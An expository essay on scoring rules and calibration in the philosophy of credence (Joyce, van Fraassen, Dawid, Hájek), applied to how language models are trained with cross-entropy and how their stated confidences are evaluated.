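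Economists care about strict propriety because they use scores as incentives. An employer who docks a forecaster's pay by the Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. Philosophers use scores to evaluate credences, whether or not anyone reports them or gets paid. For them, strict propriety means that a person with coherent credences expects those credences to be more accurate than any alternative. Joyce argues that anyone who lacked this confidence would be in an untenable position, rather like someone who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it". They would be relying on credences that they themselves judged worse than some alternative.

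### From accuracy to coherence

Before 1998, the usual defence of coherence was that incoherent credences can lead a person into bets that are sure to lose money. Joyce thought this showed at most that such credences are imprudent, and he wanted an argument based only on how well they represent the world. He started by distinguishing estimates from guesses. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in ten at-bats is either right or wrong, while an estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number, so 3.27 may be an excellent estimate even though nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce treated a credence as an estimate of a truth value, so he judged it by how close it is to that value.

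Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Exactly one of the two claims will be true, so the summed squared error will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 in each would give an error of 0.50 either way, so this person can tell without a forecast that other credences would be more accurate.

| Credences in rain and in no rain | Summed squared error | Summed logarithmic penalty | Summed absolute distance |
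|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

One set of credences dominates another if it gets a lower penalty in every possible case. Under squared error, credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain dominate credences of 0.6 and 0.6. This can be shown on a square, with the credence in rain plotted along one side and the credence in no rain up the other. The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the line. Moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both corners. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared distance from each corner falls by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

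The same thing happens with more complicated mistakes. Credences of 0.95 in heavy rain and only 0.55 in rain of any kind break the laws of probability, since heavy rain is rain. Predd and colleagues use these numbers for two abstract events and show that credences of 0.6 and 0.9, respectively, would be more accurate in every case. The summed squared error drops from 0.205 to 0.17 if it rains heavily, from 1.105 to 0.37 if it rains lightly and from 1.205 to 1.17 if it stays dry.

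Their general theorem covers any finite list of claims. It assumes that the scoring rule for each claim is strictly proper and continuous, so that small changes in a credence don't make its penalty jump, and that the overall penalty is the sum of the separate ones. Given these assumptions:

- For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set gets a lower penalty in every possible case.
- No other set of credences does at least as well as a coherent set in every possible case.

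The proof extends the picture of the square. Coherent sets of credences are exactly the weighted averages of the possible assignments of truth values, just as the coherent pairs were the points between two corners. Every rule that meets the assumptions defines a kind of distance, called a Bregman divergence. Moving an incoherent set to the nearest coherent one, as measured by this divergence, brings it closer to every possible assignment of truth values.

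Later work weakened the assumptions. Richard Pettigrew announced a version of the theorem that doesn't require adding up separate penalties. His proof had flaws, but Michael Nielsen and Pruss each found a correct one. Pruss then worked out exactly how far the continuity condition can be relaxed. The condition can't be dropped entirely, because a strictly proper rule with a jump may leave a gap among the scores that coherent credences can get, and incoherent credences whose score falls in that gap may not be dominated.

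Getting from the theorem to a rule of rationality requires one more premise, that it is irrational to hold credences dominated by other credences that are not themselves dominated. This premise is plausible as long as a person's credences don't affect the facts they are about.

The result applies to the incoherent confidences that language models state. If a model gives 50% to each of four options in a multiple-choice question with exactly one right answer, its summed squared error is 1.00 whichever option is right. Giving each option 25% would reduce the error to 0.75. The theorem guarantees that such an improvement exists, but it doesn't help find the right answer.

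### Why these measures?

Joyce's original argument placed six conditions on a measure of inaccuracy instead of assuming strict propriety. Most are mild. For example, moving a credence closer to the truth, with the others fixed, must improve accuracy. A stronger condition is that if two different sets of credences are equally accurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either. Joyce defended it by saying that if a change in one's credences doesn't improve accuracy, a further change of the same size in the same direction shouldn't either. Patrick Maher replied that this shows only that the halfway set must be at least as accurate as the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains that with this weaker condition in place of Joyce's, some measures meet all the conditions but give no argument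 for coherence.

Maher thought absolute distance a perfectly natural measure of inaccuracy. Teachers in effect use it when they average marks. In his 2009 paper, Joyce conceded that some of his earlier conditions were not well justified, but he still rejected absolute distance. Suppose a fair die is rolled. Someone with a credence of 1/6 in each face has a total absolute distance from the truth of 5/6 + 5 × 1/6 = 1.67, whichever face comes up. Someone who is certain of each face that it won't come up has a total of only 1.00, so absolute distance rates this person as more accurate, even though they believe the die will land on no face. Squared error correctly ranks the first person as more accurate, with totals of 0.83 and 1.00.

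This is a strong reason to reject absolute distance, but it does not rest on accuracy alone. We must already know, from the evidence about dice, that 1/6 is a sensible credence for a face of a fair die.

Alan Hájek raised a more general worry in *Arguments For—or Against—Probabilism?* (2008). Even if every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that dominates it, every coherent set might also have a rival that dominates it, and a mirror-image argument would then count against coherence. Hájek found the same pattern in betting arguments, since a person whose credences allow a sure loss will also accept bets that bring a sure gain. The die example supports the worry, because under absolute distance an incoherent set dominates a coherent one.

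For strictly proper scores, the second part of the theorem removes the symmetry, since no other set of credences dominates a coherent one. That answers Hájek's objection to the structure of the argument, but strict propriety still needs a defense. Joyce argues that a legitimate measure must never rule out coherent credences in advance, because any coherent credences could be the right ones given some possible evidence. Someone who learned that the objective chances of three outcomes were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and knew nothing else relevant, ought to have those credences. A measure would be faulty if, by that measure, this person should expect different credences to be more accurate.

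Hájek objects that propositions about the chances themselves may not have objective chances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same may be true of propositions in ethics and mathematics. Joyce's partial answer is that if the same standard applies to all propositions, he needs only some set of propositions that could have the chances in question, and the result will carry over to the rest. The encyclopedia also gives a harder objection. If a mischievous god convinced someone that a certain incoherent set of credences was the uniquely rational response to their evidence, parallel reasoning would protect that set from condemnation. Replying that incoherent credences can't be the rational response would assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

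Allan Gibbard doubted that a love of truth could settle which score to use. In *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2008), he imagined people who care about truth for its own sake. They want high credences in truths and low credences in falsehoods, and many improper scores, including absolute distance, reward that. Absolute distance gives a credence q a penalty of 1 − q if the claim is true and q if it is false. Changing only the second penalty, from q to −q − ln(1 − q), makes the score strictly proper. If the claim has probability p, the expected penalty is then lowest at q = p. The wish to believe truths doesn't explain why the two penalties have to match in this way.

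Gibbard's own explanation was that credences guide action. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), develops the idea with a theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish. Suppose someone will get the chance to buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price t that could be anything from 0 to 1 dollar, with all prices equally likely. A person with a credence of q in rain buys whenever t is below q. If it rains, they will have missed a profit of 1 − t at every price above q. If it stays dry, they will have wasted t at every price below q. The average losses are

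∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²/2 if it rains, and
∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q²/2 if it stays dry.

This is half the Brier score. If each price t is weighted in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), so that prices near 0 and 1 count for more, the same calculation gives the logarithmic score. In general, under some natural assumptions, averaging over possible decisions yields exactly the strictly proper scores.

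For an AI system whose answers people act on, this is probably the best justification. But it is a problem for veritism, because the reason for measuring accuracy this way is now partly practical.

Robbie Williams and Pettigrew justify strictly proper scores without mentioning decisions. They start from Frank Ramsey's remark that if a person is always going to think the same way about yellow toadstools, their best credence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion that are. Suppose two of three claims are true and someone must have the same credence in all three. Squared error is lowest at 2/3, as Ramsey's remark requires, while absolute distance is lowest at 1. If penalties are also continuous and add up across claims, this requirement picks out the strictly proper scores. But it builds agreement with frequencies into the definition of accuracy, so a veritist who relies on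 it can hardly claim that accuracy alone explains why such agreement matters.

Even if only strictly proper scores are legitimate, there are infinitely many of them, and the best replacement for the same incoherent credences may differ from one score to another. Aaron Bronfman pointed out that a replacement that is sure to do better by one score may risk doing worse by another, so there may be no replacement that a person can safely adopt. Joyce replies that this matters only if no single score is the correct one in a given context. He favours the Brier score where pure accuracy is at stake.

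One might also want a score that gives more weight to important claims, which is harmless if each claim's weight is fixed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports that Levinstein has shown strict propriety fails if the weight depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose a doctor's error about a cancer counts three times as much if the patient has cancer. A doctor with a credence of 0.5 would then minimize the expected squared penalty by reporting 0.75. It seems better to keep the credence at 0.5 and let the stakes affect the decision about treatment.

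### Can accuracy explain the value of evidence?

Deriving evidential proportioning from accuracy is harder than deriving coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the leading veritist Alvin Goldman gave the name "evidential proportionalism" to the view that matching the support of the total evidence is a virtue in a credence. A veritist must either deny that this is a virtue or show that its value comes from accuracy. The encyclopedia sketches the second option, which is to derive the principles of evidential support from accuracy one at a time.

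Conditionalization is a good example. The commuter from the opening table has a credence of 0.15 in snow with a late train and 0.05 in snow with a punctual one. They want to decide now which credence q in a late train to adopt if they see snow. The two snowy cases add

0.15(1 − q)² + 0.05q² = 0.20[(q − 0.75)² + 0.1875]

to their expected Brier penalty. This is lowest at q = 0.75, which is the conditional probability of a late train given snow. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved the general result in 2006. By the lights of someone's present credences, planning to conditionalize has the best expected accuracy.

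Evidence about chances provides a harder test of whether accuracy explains the other goals. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine a trick coin with a known chance of 0.7 of landing heads, and a person with a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These credences are incoherent, so some other pairs of credences are more accurate under the Brier score however the coin lands. The coherent pairs among them have a credence in heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, and none of the pairs, coherent or not, has a credence of 0.7 in heads. It seems the person can guarantee greater accuracy only by ignoring what they know about the chance of heads, so they may prefer to keep their current credences.

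The objection wrongly assumes that evidence supporting 0.7 for heads has no bearing on tails, since a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads has a 0.3 chance of tails. Using these chances, the expected squared error is 0.42 for credences of 0.7 and 0.3, compared with 0.51 for 0.7 and 0.6. Pettigrew has generalized this into an argument for matching known chances, based on the principle that one should avoid credences if some alternative has a better expected score under every chance function that might be the true one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument still doesn't explain why we should defer to chances in this way.

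Christopher Meacham doubts that such arguments add up to a defence of veritism. The arguments use different rules of choice, which may be incompatible, and some of the rules may reflect more than a concern for truth. With the trick coin, a person who minimizes their expected penalty, calculated from the chances, will have a credence of 0.7 in heads, while a person who minimizes the worst penalty they could get will have 0.5, whatever the chance is. Both are trying to be accurate, but they differ over how much risk to take.

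Pettigrew (2013), in *Accuracy and Evidence*, distinguishes four ways in which matching the evidence might be related to accuracy. It could be a constraint on which credences we may choose when pursuing accuracy. It could be a second goal to be weighed against accuracy, or a second goal that can't be compared with it. Or it could be a by-product of pursuing accuracy, which is the veritist's answer and Pettigrew's own.

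The by-product view has trouble explaining which credences to start with. After 8 successes in 10 trials, Carnap's rule gives a credence of 0.75 in another success with λ = 2 and 0.65 with λ = 10. The person at 0.75 expects a Brier penalty of 0.1875 for themselves and 0.1975 for the other person. The person at 0.65 expects 0.2275 for themselves and 0.2375 for the other. Each expects the other to do worse by 0.01. Strict propriety makes this inevitable, because it ensures that everyone with coherent credences expects their own to be the most accurate. The pursuit of accuracy can explain why evidence should change a person's credences, but not what they should be before any evidence comes in. If Uniqueness is true, something besides accuracy must help to determine the right credence.

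Accuracy also doesn't settle which questions are worth having an opinion on. Someone with credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can halve their total squared error by dropping one of the two opinions. Using the average error instead doesn't help, since anyone can lower it by adding trivial certainties such as "it will rain or it won't". Jennifer Carr, who began the study of this problem in 2015, compared it to the problem in ethics of ranking populations of different sizes. Joyce argued that accuracy is the most important virtue of an opinion but not the only one, and listed informativeness, simplicity and justification among the others.

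### The score that trains language models

Joyce insists that people don't choose their beliefs in order to get a good score. Language models, however, owe their token probabilities to a process that minimizes a score. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its penalty on a text is

−Σ ln P(next token | preceding tokens),

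which is the logarithmic score applied to one token after another. Engineers call it cross-entropy loss. The training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. If the token that comes next had a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if it had a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.61.

Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that minimizing the loss amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. Pretraining therefore favours calibrated token probabilities, provided the training text represents the task the model will face. Calibration is guaranteed only at the minimum loss, which real models approach but don't reach.

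The loss doesn't make the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so a forecaster allowed to be incoherent could give every token a probability of 1 and incur no penalty. Language models can't do this because their final layer rescales its outputs to total 1. This makes their probabilities for the next token coherent, but it doesn't constrain the confidences they state in words, so a model can still state confidences that add up to 200% across the answers to one question.

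A token's probability is also a poor guide to whether the token would make a true or sensible statement. After "For breakfast she had", the word "porridge" may have a probability of only 0.02, because many other words would fit just as well. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) therefore treats the chance that a token is an acceptable continuation as a separate quantity, and estimates it by adjusting the raw probability for how the rest of the distribution is spread.

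The loss also doesn't reward near misses. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) points out that cross-entropy ignores distances between the possible outcomes. If a text gives the year of a battle as 1815, the loss is the same whether the model placed its remaining probability on 1816 or on 1066.

Graham Oddie makes a similar complaint about philosophers' measures of accuracy. The flag of Suriname has one star. Someone who is certain that it has two seems closer to the truth than someone who is evenly divided between two and three, but has a larger summed squared error over the claims "one", "two" and "three" (2.0 against 1.5). Joyce had answered an earlier form of the objection by saying that a nearly true belief supports other beliefs that are true. Kepler was wrong to think that the earth's orbit is an exact ellipse,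 but his belief led to many more truths than Copernicus's belief in a circle. In the same way, the person who is sure of two stars is also sure, correctly, that there are fewer than three. But they are equally sure that the number is neither one nor three, which is false. If every such claim counts equally, the divided person still scores better. Joyce's answer seems to work only when the claims that matter are ones that the nearly true belief helps someone get right.

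The most important gap is between accuracy about text and accuracy about the world. Suppose in a certain kind of online discussion, 70% of sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that predicts these frequencies has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.999 and "Sydney" 0.001 is much closer to the truth about Australia, but its average penalty is 2.07. Training would push its probability for "Canberra" back towards 0.7.

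Pretraining still teaches models about the world. Much text is accurate, so a model that has learned the facts can predict an atlas or a table of election results better than one that hasn't. It can also learn to tell reliable texts from unreliable ones, and give "Canberra" a probability near 1 in an atlas and 0.7 in a careless discussion. Such a model may well represent which city is Australia's capital. It lowers its loss by using that knowledge in the atlas and by predicting the usual mistakes in the discussion.

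## What does calibration measure, and can it stand in for truth?

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every credence r they use, a proportion r of the claims they hold at r are true. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 because 70% of similar sentences continue that way has matched a frequency in its text, rather than the frequency with which claims are true.

Meteorologists adopted calibration as a standard early because they announce probabilities every day and soon learn what happened. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are generally well calibrated.

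### Ten claims and two systems

Suppose two AI systems assess the same ten claims, five of which are true. System A gives every claim a credence of 0.5. System B gives 0.8 to each true claim and 0.2 to each false one.

| | Credence in the five true claims | Credence in the five false claims | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| System B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

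System A assigns every claim a probability of 0.5, and half of the claims are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. System B assigns 0.8 to all the true claims and 0.2 to all the false ones, so it is miscalibrated. Yet B has a much better Brier score and is a better guide to which claims to believe.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of miscalibration in machine learning. Researchers sort claims into bins by credence, often ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin they compare the average credence with the proportion of claims that are true. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the claims:

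ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average credence in bin b − proportion true in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N is the total. For System B this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 1| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0| = 0.2.

Researchers need bins because a system may use a credence such as 0.731 only once, but the number of bins and the position of their edges affect the result. If all ten claims go into a single bin, B's average credence is 0.5 and half the claims are true, so its ECE is 0. If System A had given the true claims 0.49 and the false ones 0.51, its ECE would be 0 with a bin from 0.4 to 0.6. With a boundary at 0.5, the claims would fall into two bins with a gap of 0.51 in each, and its ECE would be 0.51.

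Small bins can also make good forecasters look poorly calibrated. If each claim in a bin has an independent 80% chance of being true, the ideal credence is 0.8. But the proportion of true claims will differ from 0.8 by an average of 0.13 in a bin of five, compared with 0.014 in a bin of 500. Ten claims are too few to show that B is underconfident, because even if its credences matched the chances exactly, all ten would turn out the way it leaned about 11% of the time. The same pattern over thousands of claims would leave no doubt.

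### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate calibration from the other things that affect a Brier score. Take a group of claims that a system holds at credence r, and let o be the proportion of them that are true. Their average squared error is

o(1 − r)² + (1 − o)r² = (r − o)² + o(1 − o).

The term (r − o)² is the squared gap between credence and frequency. The term o(1 − o) is small when nearly all the claims in the group are true or nearly all are false. Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

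Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

If group k contains n_k of the N claims, and ō is the proportion of all the claims that are true, then:

- calibration error = Σ (n_k / N)(r_k − o_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(o_k − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
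| System B | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.04 |

Uncertainty depends only on the claims, so it is the same for both systems. Resolution measures how far a system's credences separate the true claims from the false ones. B separates them completely and A not at all.

B's calibration error is easy to correct if the pattern lasts, because someone who has seen its record can read 0.8 as 1 and 0.2 as 0. Reinterpreting A's numbers doesn't help, because A gives the same number to true and false claims. Calibration error measures whether users can take a system's numbers at face value, not how well those numbers separate true claims from false ones.

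### Van Fraassen's case for calibration

Bas van Fraassen's *Calibration* (1983) is the best-known attempt to give calibration the role of truth. He wanted to defend the frequency interpretation of probability, according to which probabilities concern how often things happen. Critics such as John Maynard Keynes had asked why a person's opinions about single events should obey the laws of probability if those opinions came from estimates of frequencies.

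Credences that each come from a sensible frequency can still be incoherent. Suppose someone in Toronto is asked on a December day whether there will be any precipitation. They consult an almanac, learn that about one day in five is wet, and answer 1/5. Asked whether it will snow, they look outside, see that the day is cold and overcast, and answer 1/3. These credences are incoherent because snow is a kind of precipitation, so it can't be more probable than precipitation. The person has used different reference classes (sets of similar cases) for the two questions, all days for the first and cold, overcast December days for the second.

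One could try to prevent this with rules for choosing reference classes. Van Fraassen replied that such rules would need a justification, and he looked for one that didn't depend on how people choose their classes.

He began with two ways of judging an attitude, by whether it is reasonable and by whether events vindicate it. A decision to see a play can be reasonable given what the person knew at the time, such as the reviews and the price, but events vindicate it only if the performance turns out to be good. A decision is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it. The betting argument for coherence rests on this principle, with vindication meaning not losing money.

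A full belief is vindicated if it is true, but a dry day doesn't prove an 80% forecast of rain wrong. According to van Fraassen, such forecasts can be vindicated by how reliably they indicate actual frequencies over many days. Calibration thus plays the role for credences that truth plays for full beliefs.

His calibration lemma supports this choice. It says that a forecaster who puts each day into exactly one reference class and announces the frequency of rain in that class will be perfectly calibrated, provided the frequencies are right for the days in question. Suppose it rains on 8 of 40 calm days, 2 of 10 humid days and 30 of 50 overcast days. The forecaster announces 0.2 on the calm and humid days, and it rains on 10 of those 50, or 20%. The proof generalizes this by showing that if several separate classes each have a frequency of r, so does their union. A forecaster who does everything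 right on the frequentist's account will therefore be perfectly calibrated. The lemma also covers System A, which in effect puts all ten claims into one class.

Perfect calibration is too strict a requirement, however. With a single claim, only a credence of 0 or 1 can match the frequency. If ten claims about the same kind of event all get the same credence, only multiples of 1/10 can match. Van Fraassen therefore asked whether, with more cases, the frequencies could come as close as one likes to a person's credences.

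The extra cases have to be relevantly similar. Otherwise a person with a credence of 1/6 in rain and 1/6 in no rain could hide the mistake by adding a thousand rolls of a fair die, with a credence of 1/6 in a six each time. Van Fraassen counts two things as alike if the person gives them the same credences on every question. He also compares credences with frequencies separately for each question, so that errors about rain can't cancel errors about snow. Credences are potentially calibrated if, however small the margin of error, one can imagine enough additional cases of the right kind, with outcomes that bring every credence within that margin of the corresponding frequency.

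He then proved that credences are potentially calibrated if and only if they obey the laws of probability. The commuter from the opening table illustrates one direction. Out of 100 mornings, 15 might bring snow and a late train, 5 snow and a punctual train, 10 a late train without snow, and 70 neither. All the commuter's credences would then match the frequencies, including 0.20 for snow and 0.25 for a late train.

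Conversely, incoherent credences can't match frequencies, because frequencies obey the laws of probability. In any set of days, at least as many have precipitation as have snow. But the person in Toronto has a credence in snow that exceeds their credence in precipitation by 1/3 − 1/5 = 2/15. At least one of these credences must therefore differ from the actual frequency by 1/15 or more, whatever the weather and however many days are counted. The credences can't be vindicated, so they are unreasonable.

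Van Fraassen concluded that frequentists don't need a complete recipe for choosing reference classes. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that it will rain all day and 0.3 that it will be dry all day must have a credence of 0.5 that it will do one or the other, whichever reference classes they used. Within such constraints, people may choose their own classes. His remark that "rationality is only bridled irrationality" was an early statement of his voluntarism.

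The argument assumes that it is irrational to give up hope of vindication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* objects that this rule favours extreme risk-taking. Suppose one option pays either £0 or £100, and another pays £99 for certain. Taking the £99 rules out getting £100, but it is hardly irrational. By the same reasoning, someone might sensibly accept credences that could never be perfectly calibrated but were guaranteed to be close.

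Joyce finds van Fraassen's imagined cases ad hoc. The proof requires an unlimited number of extra, logically independent propositions to which the person gives the same credences. It is unclear why the rationality of an opinion about one election, say, should depend on whether we can add many imaginary elections like it.

### Closer to the truth but worse calibrated

Joyce's more serious objection is that calibration doesn't measure accuracy at all. The calibration of one credence depends on which other claims have the same credence. Suppose System A raises its credence in one true claim from 0.5 to 0.6 and changes nothing else. This brings it closer to the truth, and its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.241. But its calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.019, because the only claim at 0.6 is true, which gives a frequency of 1, and only four of the nine claims still at 0.5 are true.

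This can reward people for ignoring evidence. In one of Joyce's examples, a person has credences of 0.9 in two claims, for which they have strong evidence, and 0.5 in two others. They then learn that exactly two of the four claims are true, but not which two. The sensible response is to lower their credences in the two doubtful claims nearly to 0. If they only want perfect calibration, they can guarantee it by ignoring their evidence and lowering the two well-supported credences to 0.5.

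Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that in the short run a calibration score gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose System B has credences of 0.8 and 0.2, treats the ten claims as independent, and is uncertain how many are true. If it reports those credences, it should expect a calibration error of 0.032, because the number of true claims in each group of five varies by chance. If it reports 0.5 for every claim, all ten fall into one group, where the proportion of true claims varies less, and the expected calibration error falls to 0.016. Honest reporting still has the better expected Brier score, at 0.16 against 0.25. Calibration error is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and a developer who rewarded only calibration could make a system less informative.

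Defenders of calibration can reply that these objections assume what they need to prove, namely that a credence should get as close as possible to the truth about each claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 coin tosses, of which only the first lands heads. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is perfectly calibrated, while a credence of 0.993 is not, although it is much closer to the truth. Someone who thinks that credences should match frequencies will accept this result and reject the assumption.

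The reply is consistent, and System A's uninformative credences don't refute it on their own. A full belief can also be true because it rules out very little, such as the belief that it will rain or it won't. But that belief is true whatever else its holder believes, whereas the calibration of System A's credence of 0.5 in one claim depends on the other nine claims. This is why calibration is a poor substitute for accuracy.

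Van Fraassen never treated calibration as sufficient. In 1983 he described the Brier score as a combination of calibration and informativeness, and compared these with the truth and informativeness that people want from scientific theories. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), which introduced his principle of Reflection, he warned that calibration alone is not a good scoring rule. Joyce's objection therefore counts against using calibration to measure accuracy, but not against wanting credences to be both calibrated and informative.

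### Which claims belong together?

Measuring calibration always requires deciding which claims to group together. This is the reference class problem, and it affects the comparison between A and B. Suppose the five true claims are about geography and the five false ones are about medicine. System A is perfectly calibrated over all ten, but within each subject its credence differs from the share of true claims by 0.5. For System B, the difference is only 0.2. A doctor who asked only the medical questions would find A far worse calibrated than B.

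Van Fraassen let a person's own credences determine which cases are alike. That works for his theorem, since any coherent set of credences passes the test, however the person arrived at them. It is less helpful for evaluating a system. Because A gives medical and geographical claims equal credence, they would count as alike, even though A's failure to distinguish them is the problem.

Appealing instead to the frequency that would emerge if there were endlessly many similar claims requires a fact about how the further cases would turn out and a single correct way of adding them. This is controversial even for coin tosses, and for a claim such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" it is hard to say what the further cases would be.

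Another approach is to judge the process that produces a credence. *What is justified credence?* (2018) discusses an account by the philosopher Jeff Dunn, who counts a process as reliable if it is well calibrated, or nearly so, in actual and similar possible situations. Suppose Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira relies on her experience that about nine in ten days like today were followed by a sunny day, while Halim just likes the sun. Even if tomorrow is sunny, only Aafira's process would keep producing credences that match how often it is sunny.

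But one can describe the same process more or less narrowly. Someone sees a piece of red cloth on a desk and becomes confident that it is there. The process might be trusting one's eyes in any light, or trusting them only in good light, and the second is probably better calibrated. The paper's solution is to define the process by the grounds on which the person actually bases the credence. With a language model, those grounds are often unclear. Developers can still test the model separately on medical questions, legal questions and long conversations, and report each result. Separate results don't identify the one correct class, but a doctor can learn more from them than from a single figure for all questions.

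*What is justified credence?* also argues that even if a credence is justified exactly when it comes from a well-calibrated process, calibration would not explain why people value justification. The explanation would also need a link to something of epistemic value, such as accuracy.

### Must a coherent forecaster expect to be calibrated?

Dawid considered a coherent forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns whether it rained before making the next forecast. An observer may select days by any rule that uses only information available at the time of each forecast, such as picking days with a forecast near 30% or days that follow a rainy day. Dawid proved that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

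This is because the forecast already accounts for everything the forecaster knows. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected difference between tomorrow's outcome and tomorrow's forecast is therefore 0. Over a long run, the positive and negative differences should cancel.

These selections can reveal faults that ordinary calibration misses. In the alternating sequence on which Carnap's function failed, half the objects are B and the function's probabilities stay near 1/2, so it is well calibrated in the long run. But among the objects that come straight after a B, none is B, and the function's probabilities are still near 1/2.

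Dawid saw his theorem as a problem for coherence. Each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. Suppose the maximum exceeds it on 80 of 100 days. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. An ordinary person would conclude that their guesses had been too low. But a coherent forecaster must attribute the record to luck, because each forecast was supposed to take the earlier results into account already. For the same reason, Dawid argued, it is incoherent for a forecaster to settle on a probability of 30% and then change it to 20% because of a poor record they already knew about.

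A coherent forecaster can still learn from mistakes by giving some initial credence to patterns that would produce them. But Oakes (1985) showed, in a reply to Dawid, that every forecasting rule would be miscalibrated under some possible pattern of events. For example, the chance of rain might be 80% whenever the rule gives 30%. This is close to Putnam's argument against Carnap, in which each new object contradicts the latest prediction.

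A forecaster's confidence in their own calibration is therefore no evidence that they are calibrated. Seidenfeld similarly concluded that, with feedback, every coherent forecaster is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run, so this expectation gives no reason to prefer one forecaster to another. Only comparing their forecasts with outcomes can provide such a reason.

Dawid's result also requires feedback, but a language model usually answers thousands of people without being told which answers were right. Suppose System A's ten claims all came from one source and were either all true or all false. A credence of 0.5 in each could be exactly right on the evidence, but the fraction that were true would have to be 0 or 1. The system would be certain to be miscalibrated on those claims, even before anyone checked them, but this would give it no reason to change any of its credences.

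### Chance as the target

Alan Hájek has proposed a target that doesn't require grouping claims. In unpublished work described by Cariani (2016) in *Chance, Credence and Circles*, he suggests that a credence is vindicated by matching the objective chance. An objective chance is a probability that belongs to the situation itself, whatever anyone believes about it, such as the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour.

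Cariani gives the example of Diana, who is about to take a three-point shot. Steph is certain that Diana's chance of scoring is 0.4, but has a credence of 0.9 that she will score. If Diana scores, Steph's credence gets a Brier penalty of 0.01, while a credence of 0.4 would have got 0.36. If we instead measure squared distance from the chance, Steph's error is 0.25 and that of a credence of 0.4 is 0, whether or not Diana scores. This standard identifies what is wrong with Steph's opinion before Diana shoots. Since chances obey the laws of probability, a single argument from this standard could justify both coherence and matching known chances.

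Pettigrew objects that chances summarize the truths about a world and lose information in doing so. Someone who values credences only for their accuracy has no obvious reason to aim at chances when the truth would be a better target. Van Fraassen could not easily accept Hájek's proposal either, because in his 1983 paper he tries to keep objective probabilities from leading to a belief in propensities, or built-in tendencies of single events.

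The proposal explains why A sometimes seems better than B. If the ten claims are predictions about future tosses of a fair coin, A's credences match every chance, and B was just lucky. But most of the factual questions people ask a chatbot are about matters already settled. On the usual view, the chance of a settled claim is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so for these questions aiming at chance is the same as aiming at truth. The proposal also gives no target for propositions that have no chances, a problem Hájek himself raised for Joyce.

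## Can a system be perfectly calibrated and tell us nothing?

System A achieved perfect calibration by giving every claim a credence of 0.5. A system can also get a good calibration record in several other ways with little or no knowledge of the subject. These methods rely on different features of calibration measures, so a remedy for one may not work on the others.

### Five easy strategies

The simplest way to be calibrated without being informative is to always announce the base rate, the overall proportion of claims that are true. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can say 30% every morning without looking outside. This works because calibration error doesn't reward giving different credences to different claims. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove a stronger result for earlier calibration measures. Replacing every forecast with the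 average of all the forecasts never raises the calibration error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it.

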